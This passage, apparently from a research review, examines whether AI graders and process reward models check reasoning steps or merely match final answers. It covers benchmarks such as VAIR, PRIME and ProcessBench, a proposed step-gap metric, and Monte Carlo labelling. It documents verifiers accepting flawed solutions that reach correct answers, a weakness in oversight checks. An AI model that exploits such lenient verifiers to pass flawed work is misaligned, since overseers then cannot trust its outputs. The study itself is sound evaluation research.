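Deleting a premise makes the problem unsolvable, so a verifier can detect the flaw without checking any steps. It tries to solve the class problem, finds that the question doesn't give the number of students, and rejects the solution. As *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) explains, when a premise is missing, either no value or several values fit the question. Missing premises make up 26% of VAIR, so a solve-and-compare verifier that always noticed them would detect 26% of the flaws.

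However, models often fail to notice that a problem is unanswerable. *TreeCut* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 84% of a set of answerable word problems but recognised only 39% of their unanswerable counterparts, even though the prompt told it to point out insufficient conditions. At that rate, solving the problems afresh would expose about 10% of the flaws in VAIR. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer work also finds gaps. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) presents 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, altered in six ways, and no model it compared did well on all six.

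To see how much this matters for a particular verifier, the builder can give it the altered problem without any solution and sort its replies into the three groups used in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025): it says the conditions are insufficient, gives the original answer, or gives a different one. A solve-and-compare verifier would accept the flawed solution only when it gives the original answer. If the verifier usually recognises that the problem is unsolvable, its success on these items is weak evidence of step checking, and the builder should report them separately from the other three kinds.

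The check can fail because the solution itself may supply the missing number. A verifier that reads "24/2 = 12" might treat the 24 as given and find no errors, although it would have detected that the number was missing from the question alone.

### Inserted flaws or natural ones

Inserted flaws are easy to produce, the builder knows where they are, and the test can include the same solution with and without them. But they may not resemble the mistakes that models actually make. When Tang and colleagues had a model insert errors into correct solutions, the errors were simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic errors and confused variables. Shuffling the steps is also unrealistic, because few solvers would write them in random order. Of the six kinds of natural flaw that Mang and colleagues found behind right answers, only miracle steps closely resemble anything in VAIR, where a deleted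 step can leave a result with no derivation. VAIR has no counterpart to neglected conditions, the most common kind in their sample.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) offers a way to check whether artificial errors resemble a model's own. The researchers collected 100 multiplications in which a model had made a calculation error, cut each one off just before the error, and generated 10,000 artificial errors for that point. Nearly all the model's own errors appeared among the artificial ones. This check works for multiplication, where a wrong step is a wrong number, but it would be much harder for an algebra problem in which the solver forgot to consider a case.

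Natural flaws avoid this difficulty but take far longer to label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Labelling 200 solutions took over 500 hours, an average of more than two and a half hours each. Most of the problems (78.5%) are open-ended, such as proofs, so a verifier can't pass by recalling a known answer. Using open-ended problems is a different way to defeat answer matching. It suits anyone who wants to use the verifier on proofs, but it is less informative about what the verifier would do when there is an answer to compare.

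For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected model-written solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. They had 18 experts label each one twice, once for whether the final answer is right and once for whether the whole solution is right. The finished benchmark has 2,530 solutions. In one example, a solver uses the circumference formula to find the area of a circle of radius 2 and gets 2π × 2 = 4π, which happens to be the correct area.

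PRIME's method of selecting solutions could hide the worst failures. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each solution eight times, and PRIME kept only those on which the model's verdicts varied. This removes easy cases, but it also removes flawed solutions that the model accepted every time. If the model accepts a flawed solution with probability 0.95 on each trial, it will accept it all eight times with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about two thirds of such solutions would be removed. PRIME may therefore overstate how well GPT-OSS-120B, and models that tend to miss the same flaws, catch these flaws.

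Inserted flaws are better than natural ones for testing whether a verifier checks steps at all, because they can be so simple that a verifier that checks steps should catch them. To predict how many flawed solutions the verifier will accept in use, the builder needs natural solutions from the solver whose work it will judge.

### Making the wrong-answer control match

In VAIR, the wrong-answer solutions contain arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas and misread questions, while the flawed solutions with correct answers have missing or shuffled steps. A verifier may reject more of the wrong-answer solutions partly because arithmetic mistakes are easier to detect than missing or shuffled steps.

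A closer match starts from one correct solution. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a prompt for inserting exactly one error that changes the answer while leaving the other steps alone. In its example, Sara buys four apples at $2 and two oranges at $3. The correct solution adds 8 and 6 to get 14, while the flawed one has 2 × 3 = 5 and gets 8 + 5 = 13. To make a flawed version with the right answer, the builder can keep "2 × 3 = 5" and write "8 + 5 = 14". Both flawed versions then contain the same false line, and the one ending in 14 contains a second. If a verifier accepts that version more often, the reason cannot be that its errors were harder to find.

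The circle problem gives a pair of solutions with the same number of errors. The formulas πr² and 2πr agree only when r = 2, so a solution that uses 2πr for the area gets the right answer for a radius of 2 but gets 6π instead of 9π for a radius of 3. Both solutions use the same reasoning and correct arithmetic. A builder can make many such pairs by finding a common misconception and choosing numbers for which it happens to give the right answer.

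### Style and contamination

A verifier can also pick up clues from the writing style. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all of VAIR's circular arguments, under instructions to be confident, verbose and academic. In one, it works out the number of trucks in a toy collection by appealing to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". A verifier could learn to reject arguments written this way without detecting that they are circular. The natural control would be sound solutions in the same pompous style, but VAIR has none. Models detected most of the circular arguments, and testing them on plainly written versions would show how many they still detect.

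To check whether style had helped models spot the wrong-answer solutions, Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 new ones imitating the tone, notation and layout of the original sound solutions, and tested five models on them. All five still caught most of the errors, missing between 1 and 27 of the 240. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the most, 11%, compared with 2.6% of the original wrong-answer solutions. The original style may have helped it, or the new solutions may have hidden their errors better because they were terser.

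Public problem sets also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that a model has already seen the test material in training. To reduce this risk, Sun and colleagues took almost half of VAIR from ProcessBench, whose solutions date from 2024. But Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, took these problems from the existing GSM8K and MATH test sets, so although the solutions are newer than those in the other half of VAIR, the questions and answers are just as old.

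Knowing the answers in advance would not help a verifier on VAIR's flawed solutions with correct answers, because it would make answer matching easier, and answer matching accepts those solutions. Remembering the original solution could help, since the verifier might notice a missing line. Sun and colleagues found similar accuracy on the older and newer solutions, which suggests that this had little effect. But VAIR is now public, and later models may have trained on it. A builder can avoid most of these problems by changing the numbers. With 36 students instead of 24, the class problem works the same way and the answer is 6.

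### Flaws that competent graders dispute

Whether a missing step makes a solution invalid depends on how much the reader can be expected to fill in. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study had the same rubric as the models but did little better than chance on missing steps. They were members of the public with at least a secondary education, so mathematics teachers might agree more. Still, if most careful readers would accept a solution, a verifier that accepts it has not clearly made a mistake.

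The builder can identify disputed items by having several competent people grade each item under the same rubric before any model sees it. Discarding the disputed items would make the labels more reliable but leave mainly obvious flaws, so it is better to report the disputed items separately. Accepting solutions that every grader rejected is much stronger evidence against a verifier than accepting disputed ones.

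Asking only about the whole solution avoids some disagreements over individual steps. Pandit and colleagues mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, even if it follows correctly, while many teachers would give credit for it. The choice affects how many steps count as faulty but not the verdict on the solution, because the solution contains the earlier mistake either way.

### What to report

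The basic result is the acceptance rate for each combination of steps and answer, which together show what a single accuracy figure hides. The most useful comparison is between the two groups with right answers:

step gap = acceptance rate for sound solutions with right answers − acceptance rate for flawed solutions with right answers.

Since the answers are right in both groups, an answer matcher treats them alike and gets a step gap of zero. A perfect step checker gets 100 points. The corresponding comparison between the two groups with flawed steps shows how much a right answer helps a bad solution:

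answer gap = acceptance rate for flawed solutions with right answers − acceptance rate for flawed solutions with wrong answers.

The table gives both gaps for some hypothetical verifiers, assuming that a solver's own wrong answers never match the wrong answer it is judging.

| Verifier | Accepts sound, right answer | Accepts flawed, right answer | Accepts flawed, wrong answer | Step gap | Answer gap |
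|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect step checker | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Perfect answer matcher | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Solve-and-compare, solving 60% of problems | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0 | 60 |
| Checks steps half the time, otherwise matches answers | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The detection rate alone is not enough. The third verifier rejects 40% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, but it also rejects 40% of the sound ones. The wrong-answer control is needed because a verifier that accepts everything, like the last one, also has a step gap of zero.

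A large step gap shows that the verifier responds to something other than the answer, but that could be writing style. So the builder should also read a sample of the verifier's explanations and count how many identify the planted flaw.

Overall accuracy on PRIME understates how much verifiers can differ on flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. CompassVerifier-32B, which is designed to compare answers, gave the right verdict on 73% of the whole benchmark, against 82% for GPT-OSS-120B. On those flawed solutions alone, Wang and colleagues report 5% for CompassVerifier and 46% for GPT-OSS-120B.

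Averaging a verifier's accuracy on sound and flawed work is better than pooling the results, but it can still make a lenient verifier look better than it is. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates the two errors behind such an average, accepting a faulty step and rejecting a sound one. In Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 averaged 56% across correct and incorrect steps, but its F1, calculated as in ProcessBench, was only 25. Together, these scores imply that one accuracy was about 98% and the other about 14%. Pandit and colleagues report that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct, so the higher figure must be for correct steps and the lower for incorrect ones. Even F1 groups flawed solutions that reach the right answer with those that reach a wrong one, so it cannot replace the step gap.

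The margin of error on a gap is roughly 2√(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m), where a and b are the acceptance rates for the two sets of solutions, and n and m are the sizes of those sets. If a verifier accepts 90% of 200 sound solutions and 30% of 200 flawed ones, the step gap is 60 points, plus or minus 8. Reporting results separately for each kind of flaw requires more items. With about 250 of each kind, as in VAIR, the margin on a single acceptance rate can be as large as 6 points.

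Another format removes the effect of strictness. The builder shows the verifier a sound and a flawed solution with the same right answer, in random order, and asks which is better reasoned. An answer matcher can only guess, so it scores 50%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests AI judges for a related bias it calls "fallacy oversight", which means ignoring errors in the steps and looking only at the result. However, comparing two solutions is easier than judging one alone, because the differences between them point to the flaw. A verifier that picks the better solution every time may still accept the flawed one when it sees it alone, and most verifiers judge solutions one at a time.

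## How language models used as graders do on such a test

Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on VAIR, using high reasoning effort where that setting was available. All nine did well on both controls, but the share of flawed solutions with right answers that they detected ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Mathematical ability cannot explain this range, because even o1 could solve nearly all the problems.

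The table shows the two best models, the three worst, and a group of people who graded some of the same material. GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models' gaps are ranges because they are calculated from the lowest and highest acceptance rates on the controls, which were 90.5% to 96.6% for sound solutions and 0.1% to 2.6% for solutions with wrong answers.

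| Grader | Accepts flawed, right answer | Step gap | Answer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.8% | 16–22 | 72–75 |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% | 42–48 | 46–48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% | 44–50 | 44–46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 69–76 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% | 74–80 | 14–17 |
| 195 people, grade-school problems only | 25.5% | 58 | 6 |

A perfect answer matcher would have a step gap of 0 and an answer gap of 100. None of these models relied on the answer alone, although o1 came fairly close.

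Counting any grade below 3 as a detection did little to inflate most models' detection rates, because when they marked a flawed solution down, they usually gave it 0 or 1. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave 19.9% of the flawed solutions with right answers a grade of 2.

Five models also graded 240 wrong-answer solutions written in the style of the originals. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the most of these, at 11%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five on VAIR, missed 21% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The models therefore did not catch wrong-answer solutions simply by recognising how Gemini 3 Flash writes.

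But the published example subtracts 3,000 from 18,000 and gets 12,000, which is easier to spot than a deleted line. Some of the answer gap could therefore still come from the difference in the kind of error.

### People on the same task

Sun and colleagues recruited 195 US adults online. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions: three sound ones, three with wrong answers, and three with right answers but flawed steps. Participants used the same rubric and examples as the models, never saw the same problem twice, and earned a small bonus for each correct item.

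They solved 80.8% of the problems, passed 83.1% of the sound solutions and caught 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers. They caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, only 6.3 points below their solving rate. Even Claude Fable 5 dropped by at least 11 points.

People were less reliable than the models on both controls, but a correct final answer did little to make them accept bad reasoning. They accepted 25.5% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 81% if they had solved each problem themselves and checked only whether the answers matched.

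Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperformed most of the models. The comparison is uneven because people judged only grade-school problems, while 522 of VAIR's 1,001 items come from the harder MATH set. The models did worse on those items, and people who had trouble following the algebra probably would too. The human result is good evidence that ordinary adults can notice such flaws in simple problems, but weaker evidence that they grade better than GPT-5.4 or GPT-6 Astra.

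People's clear weakness was missing steps, where they passed roughly half of the flawed solutions.

### Which flaws get through

The nine models caught most of the circular arguments. Many did badly on shuffled steps, and all did badly on missing steps. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models with public weights, which they used to study the causes of the failures. The table gives the share of each kind of flaw that three of these models caught.

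| Kind of flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| Missing premise | 68% | 63% | 73% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% | 17% | 50% |
| Missing step | 41% | 14% | 38% |

A total score on VAIR therefore depends heavily on the test's mix of flaws. A grader that caught every circular argument and nothing else would score 25.6%, almost the same as o1. One that also caught every missing premise, but no shuffled or missing steps, would score 51.3%, almost the same as GPT-5. Neither model necessarily behaved this way, but all the models would have scored higher on a test with more circular arguments and fewer deleted lines.

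*C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark in which model judges look for altered reasoning steps, offers a possible explanation for the pattern. It reports that OpenAI's o4-mini more often caught altered steps containing concrete mathematical objects, such as fractions and square roots. The altered steps it wrongly accepted more often contained procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". A judge can recompute a fraction, but to reject a plausible remark about procedure it has to check whether the remark follows from the earlier steps. A judge that only recomputes will also miss shuffled or deleted lines, because every remaining calculation is still correct.

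The models also caught fewer flaws in solutions to MATH problems than to GSM8K problems, which are easier. The mix of flaws cannot explain this, because shuffled and missing steps make up 49% of the MATH items and 48% of the GSM8K items. This may be because solutions to harder problems normally skip more routine algebra, so another omission stands out less.

The models also wrote more when grading flawed solutions with right answers than when solving the problems, while people spent less time grading than solving. Sun and colleagues interpret the extra length as a sign that the task is hard for models. The length doesn't show that the models checked the reasoning carefully, since a grader that solves the problem, compares the answers and explains its mark will also write more than a model that only solves it.

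### Are the flaws really flaws?

Someone could defend many of the lenient grades. Sun and colleagues reply that they had told the graders, through detailed instructions and examples, to penalise this kind of reasoning. That reply is more convincing for some flaws than for others.

The shuffled solution to the class problem begins with "24 − 20 = 4" and only later shows where the 20 comes from. Every line is true and nothing is missing, so a reader can reorder the lines into a complete derivation. The order is just bad presentation to someone who wants to know whether the reasoning can be trusted, but it may be more serious to a teacher, because a student who writes the conclusion before the figures it depends on may not understand why it holds.

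The reply is strong here because one of the graded examples is a shuffled solution that gets 1 out of 3. A model that gives full marks to another shuffled solution has not followed its instructions, whether or not the rule is a good one. But that failure is weak evidence of whether the model would accept a false statement.

Missing steps are harder to judge, because no graded example shows one and people disagreed about them. Experts' standards also differ. Pandit and colleagues follow the strict marking used in competitions and give no credit for a claim that X follows from Y if the solution has not properly justified Y. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or some extra justification would fix. Under that scheme, the subtraction missing from the solution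 about Henry's bicycle trip would almost certainly be recoverable.

A grader can avoid much of this dispute by giving more than one verdict. For PRIME, Wang and colleagues use a prompt that asks separately whether the process is correct, whether the result is correct, and whether the answer is "perfect", which also requires that it have no lesser imperfections. A grader could then call Henry's solution correct but imperfect. VAIR's scale allows a similar distinction, since a 2 is for work with minor errors, but the models seldom gave that score. A model that noticed a gap and thought it trivial could have taken off one mark, and Sun and colleagues would have counted that as a detection. The dispute over how serious the gaps are therefore does not fully justify the models' giving full marks.

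Some of the circular arguments are borderline cases too. In one, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the solution has to find the number of trucks. One of its invented principles describes 20 as the value that, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60. This puts the equation t + 2t = 60 into words, where t is the number of trucks, and gives a value that satisfies it. Because the equation has only one solution, showing that 20 fits would prove the answer. The text asserts that 20 fits but leaves the reader to work out that 20 + 40 = 60.

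GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It described the sentence about the total as valid reasoning and the invented principles as unnecessary. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote the equation. The student didn't write it in symbols, but the sentence expresses most of its meaning, so their criticism seems too harsh. Deducting one mark for the missing sum would have been reasonable. Other circular arguments contain less reasoning, such as an example solution in the instructions for generating them, which concludes that 13 is prime "because it satisfies the condition of being 13". The models caught most of the circular arguments, so borderline cases among them cannot have lowered the scores much.

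### How much depends on the disputed items

Shuffled and missing steps account for 487 of VAIR's 1,001 flawed solutions. o1 accepted 749 flawed solutions in total, so even if all 487 disputed items were excluded, it would still have accepted at least 262 of the other 514, which contain circular arguments or missing premises. That is just over half, so the objections can't explain all of o1's failures. GPT-5 accepted about 484 flawed solutions, so all its failures could be among the disputed items. The same is true of every model that scored higher.

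GPT-5's results on natural errors also suggest that leniency about gaps and order explains part of its low score. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues asked it to label each step of olympiad solutions written by strong models, and counted a solution as rejected if GPT-5 marked any step wrong. Its average accuracy on sound and flawed solutions was 89.7%. Its F1 was almost the same, which implies that it rejected at least 85% of the flawed solutions. Most of the problems were open-ended, so GPT-5 could seldom have found the flawed solutions by comparing final answers. A model that can find mistakes in olympiad proofs can surely see when a number appears before its derivation, so on VAIR GPT-5 probably excused some flaws it noticed, as well as missing others.

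Excusing small gaps only partly explains why other models accept invalid proofs. Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and experts with doctoral training judged whether each was valid. Eleven model configurations accepted between 26% and 62% of the invalid proofs. The table shows four of these configurations.

| Grader | Accepts valid proofs | Accepts invalid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs for the right reason |
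|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 35% |

These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, because Kong and colleagues kept plausible ones on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed. A proof problem states its conclusion in advance, so the graders had no final answer to calculate and compare, yet they often accepted invalid proofs. Some failures on VAIR may likewise come from a general tendency to accept plausible mathematics, which a correct final answer strengthens.

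Detection rates can overstate how well a grader identifies errors, as the last column shows. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that agreed sufficiently with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on the wrong error or an inadequate reason. VAIR's detection rates may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

### Whether newer models are better

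Newer models generally did better on VAIR. Within OpenAI's series, detection rose from 25.2% for o1 to 51.6% for GPT-5, and the two best models overall, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are recent. But progress has not been steady. DeepSeek-R1, which came out before GPT-5, scored 53.7%, and the difference between those two models is well within the margin of error.

A single model's score can also change between runs. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested six models, and GPT-5.4 came last with 47.9%, behind GPT-5 with 52.5%. In the latest version, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, from 78.6% to 78.9%. The latest version specifies high reasoning effort, which may explain GPT-5.4's improvement, but a difference of a few points is still not a good reason to choose one model over another.

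Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve how their models evaluate reasoning. They point out that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 do better especially on missing premises and shuffled steps. The graded examples illustrate these same two kinds of flaw, so the leading models may have become better at applying examples without becoming much better at checking steps in general. They are still weak on missing steps, which no example illustrates, and this fits that explanation. One could test it by removing the examples of missing premises and shuffled steps and seeing whether the leading models keep their advantage.

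### Logic, code and science

VAIR covers only mathematics, and there is less evidence from other subjects. The closest match to its missing steps comes from formal logic. *LogicGraph* compares two derivations of "Controlled", the one that doesn't cite the necessary rule and another that does. The formal checker accepted only the one that cited the rule, while the language models accepted both. The pair is well matched, and the standard is clear because the task requires each step to follow from the cited premises. However, it is a single example, so it shows that the failure occurs in logic but doesn't show how often.

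Automated theorem provers could allow larger tests of this kind. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to translate a problem and its written solution into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A prover then checks each step and looks for a valid path to the conclusion. Test builders could use the results to label solutions without hiring experts. The translations would still need checking, because the model might add a premise that the solution lacks, as a lenient grader does.

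*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of arguments about whether a proposed program is correct. One subset contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on the program but misidentify what is wrong with it. A grader that checks only the verdict would accept all of them. To score well, a model must explain the flaw in the argument in a way that matches an expert's explanation. Because the subset contains no sound arguments, it cannot show whether a model that finds fault with these would also find fault with sound ones.

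The same collection covers medicine, science, law and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. In most of this material the errors lead to a wrong conclusion, so a grader that has the right conclusion can reject the flawed work without finding the error. Good results there would not show that a model can reject flawed reasoning when the final answer is right.

A small study of scientific code found more encouraging results. *Solver to System* (2026) asked models whether simulation code was valid, then had another language model judge their reasons for calling code invalid. An expert in the relevant equations independently reviewed 20 of these explanations. The expert and the judge agreed in 18 cases on whether the explanation made false claims about the code. In the other two, the judge was stricter, reporting false claims where the expert saw none.

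It may have helped that the judge had to say whether an explanation named a real defect and whether it made false claims, instead of giving one grade to the whole as in VAIR. The 90% agreement rate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 70% to 97%, because it comes from only 20 cases.

GPT-OSS-120B's low score on PRIME's flawed solutions with correct answers suggests that the weakness extends beyond school mathematics, because PRIME includes science and engineering problems. But the score covers all of PRIME's subjects together, so it does not show how the model would do on any one of them, such as physics.

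Test builders can adapt the method in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) to other subjects. One model answers a question correctly but gives a deliberately wrong explanation, without hinting at the error, and another must say whether the answer and the reasoning are both correct. This requires only questions with known answers, so it could work as easily for history or biology as for algebra. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the explanations, because the first model may accidentally give a valid one.

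## How process reward models do, and what their training labels teach them

Process reward models (PRMs) seem well placed to avoid answer matching, because they score each step using only the problem and the work so far. When a PRM scores the coat student's "20% of 80 is 20", its input does not yet include the 100.

A PRM can still track the answer by forecasting it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of step t as

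q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t),

which measures how promising the solution is at that point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a model to judge whether each step is correct, and notes that some researchers define PRMs as forecasters. The two usually agree, because an error normally lowers the chance of a right answer. They disagree when an error is easy to repair or happens to cancel out, and when a sound step belongs to a problem that the solver will probably get wrong anyway. Which of them a PRM learns depends largely on its training labels.

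### Labels from people

The most widely used human labels come from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mainly showed annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. This made the labels more informative, but annotators saw relatively few solutions with right answers, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

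The researchers tested their PRM with best-of-N selection and counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was right. The PRM chose a solution with a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, more than either majority voting or a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

Lightman and colleagues also recognised that checking only the final answer mislabels flawed solutions that reach the right answer. In a smaller experiment, they trained models to give one score per solution, with labels from either answer checks or their large PRM. The models trained on the PRM's labels were better at choosing solutions, which they attribute to the PRM's better handling of these flawed solutions.

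### How Monte Carlo labelling works

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo labelling, which requires only problems with known answers. To label step t, a program cuts the solution off after that step and has a language model, the completer, continue from there k times. The label is the share of continuations that succeed:

c_t = (continuations that reach the known answer) / k.

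Developers can train on this fraction, called a soft label, or convert it to a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. With the common choice of eight continuations per step (k = 8), a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that the method avoids human annotation of each step but still depends on the final answer.

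Suppose the program cuts off the coat student's solution after "20% of 80 is 20". A continuation can reach 100 by adding 80 and 20, as the student did. A strong completer can also detect the error, abandon the method and calculate 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. Both count as successes. If a quarter of continuations reach 100, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, so the false step will usually get a hard label of 1.

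Repairs also distort the labels of solutions with wrong answers. Another student writes, "20% of 80 is 16, so 80 + 16 = 96. Answer: 96." The addition is the invalid step, but a strong completer might check the result, find that 20% off 96 leaves 76.80, and start again. If it does this once in eight attempts, the addition gets a hard label of 1. The line "Answer: 96" gets 0, because nothing can follow it. The labels then place the error one step too late, at the stated answer.

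The problem is more fundamental when a solution reaches the right answer, because the solution itself shows that each of its steps, including the flawed ones, can lead there. If the same model wrote the solution and generates the continuations, every step has some chance of leading to the right answer, so with enough continuations every hard label would be 1. Eight continuations from a flawed step can all fail, but this is likely only if the step nearly always leads to a wrong answer.

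Weak completers cause the opposite error. If a completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step on a hard problem, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a label of 0.

### Three sources of labels compared

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs on labels from different sources. They collected 860,000 model-written solutions and labelled the steps twice, once using the Monte Carlo method and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge each step. They also used PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels. The table gives each PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench, where it must locate the first error, and its accuracy in choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven problem sets.

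| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (own data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best results on ProcessBench, although they were the fewest and covered only MATH problems. The fairest comparison is between Monte Carlo labels and a judge's labels for the same solutions. The Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9, but much worse on Omni-MATH, with 19.8 against 36.1. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels passed only 54% of the sound solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 95%. A PRM that forecasts success would be expected to have a low pass rate here, because even a sound start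 to an olympiad problem often leads to a wrong answer. But another Monte Carlo PRM, trained on Math-Shepherd, passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and located only 4% of the errors.

The Math-Shepherd PRM came last on both tests, but the best-of-8 order of the other three PRMs is the reverse of their ProcessBench order. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a warning about best-of-N tests. The reversal is weak evidence, because the three PRMs' best-of-8 scores are within one percentage point of each other, and about two thirds of the gap between the top and bottom scores comes from a single problem set, Minerva Math. All four PRMs did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The results are stronger evidence that best-of-8 accuracy barely distinguishes PRMs that differ greatly in their ability to locate errors.

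### Why best-of-N selection rewards answer tracking

A best-of-N test normally checks only the final answer of the chosen solution. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive a formula that helps show why this matters. Suppose a share p of the samples are good, and a verifier accepts all of these along with a share α of the bad ones. As N grows, the chance that the selected sample is good approaches

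p / (p + (1 − p)α).

A verifier's score depends on whether a "good" solution means one with the right answer or one with sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, 30% reach the right answer through flawed steps, and 20% end in a wrong answer. A verifier that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one scores 100% under the first definition. Under the second, it accepts 60% of the bad solutions, and the formula gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%. A perfect step checker would score 100% under both definitions, so a test that checks only answers cannot distinguish the two verifiers.

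The test can even favour the answer tracker when no candidate is sound. Suppose the two candidates for the coat problem are the student's solution ending in 100 and the one ending in 96. Both use the same invalid method, and the first also contains a false calculation. A step checker could reasonably score the second higher, but a best-of-2 test would count that as a failure because 100 is the correct answer. Such cases should be more common on hard problems, where right answers more often rest on flawed reasoning.

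A developer who keeps whichever version of a PRM does best on such a test may therefore select for answer tracking. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in publicly released PRMs by recording which step in each solution got the lowest score, since that score largely determines the verdict on the whole solution. For EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, it was the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions. A PRM that checks steps would also score the final step lowest in some solutions, because that step can contain an error or lose points for an earlier one. But the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues later released did so in a much smaller share of the same solutions.

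*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* concludes that optimising for best-of-N has shifted process reward models (PRMs) from judging the process to judging the outcome. The shift seems real, but its cause is less certain. The two EurusPRMs and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B were trained on labels based on final answers, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody had selected PRMs by their best-of-N scores. A clearer test would train several versions of one PRM on the same labels and compare the version that scores highest on best-of-N with the one that locates errors best.

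The best way to combine step scores also depends on what a PRM has learned. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or model judgments. Suppose a PRM scores the steps of a sound solution to a hard problem 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, because the right answer becomes more likely as the work proceeds. The minimum is 0.3 and the product is 0.18, so both rules would penalise the solution because the problem is hard. Using only the last score avoids this, but in practice it makes the PRM an answer checker.

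### Finding flaws behind right answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs located the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step, and averaged the results over the benchmark's four problem sets. PRMs released by other groups averaged between 9.7% and 27.8%. For comparison, the team trained one PRM on Math-Shepherd, which averaged 3.8%, and one on PRM800K, which averaged 38.2%. The PRMs the team released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72B version, averaged 53.9% and 58.1%.

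These averages give the 7 cases from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the table below also gives the share of all 521 cases. The last two columns compare flawed MATH solutions that reach the right answer with those that reach a wrong one. The wrong-answer figures are each PRM's published total minus the right-answer cases.

| PRM | Training labels | Average over four sets | Share of all 521 | MATH, right answer | MATH, wrong answer |
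|---|---|---|---|---|---|
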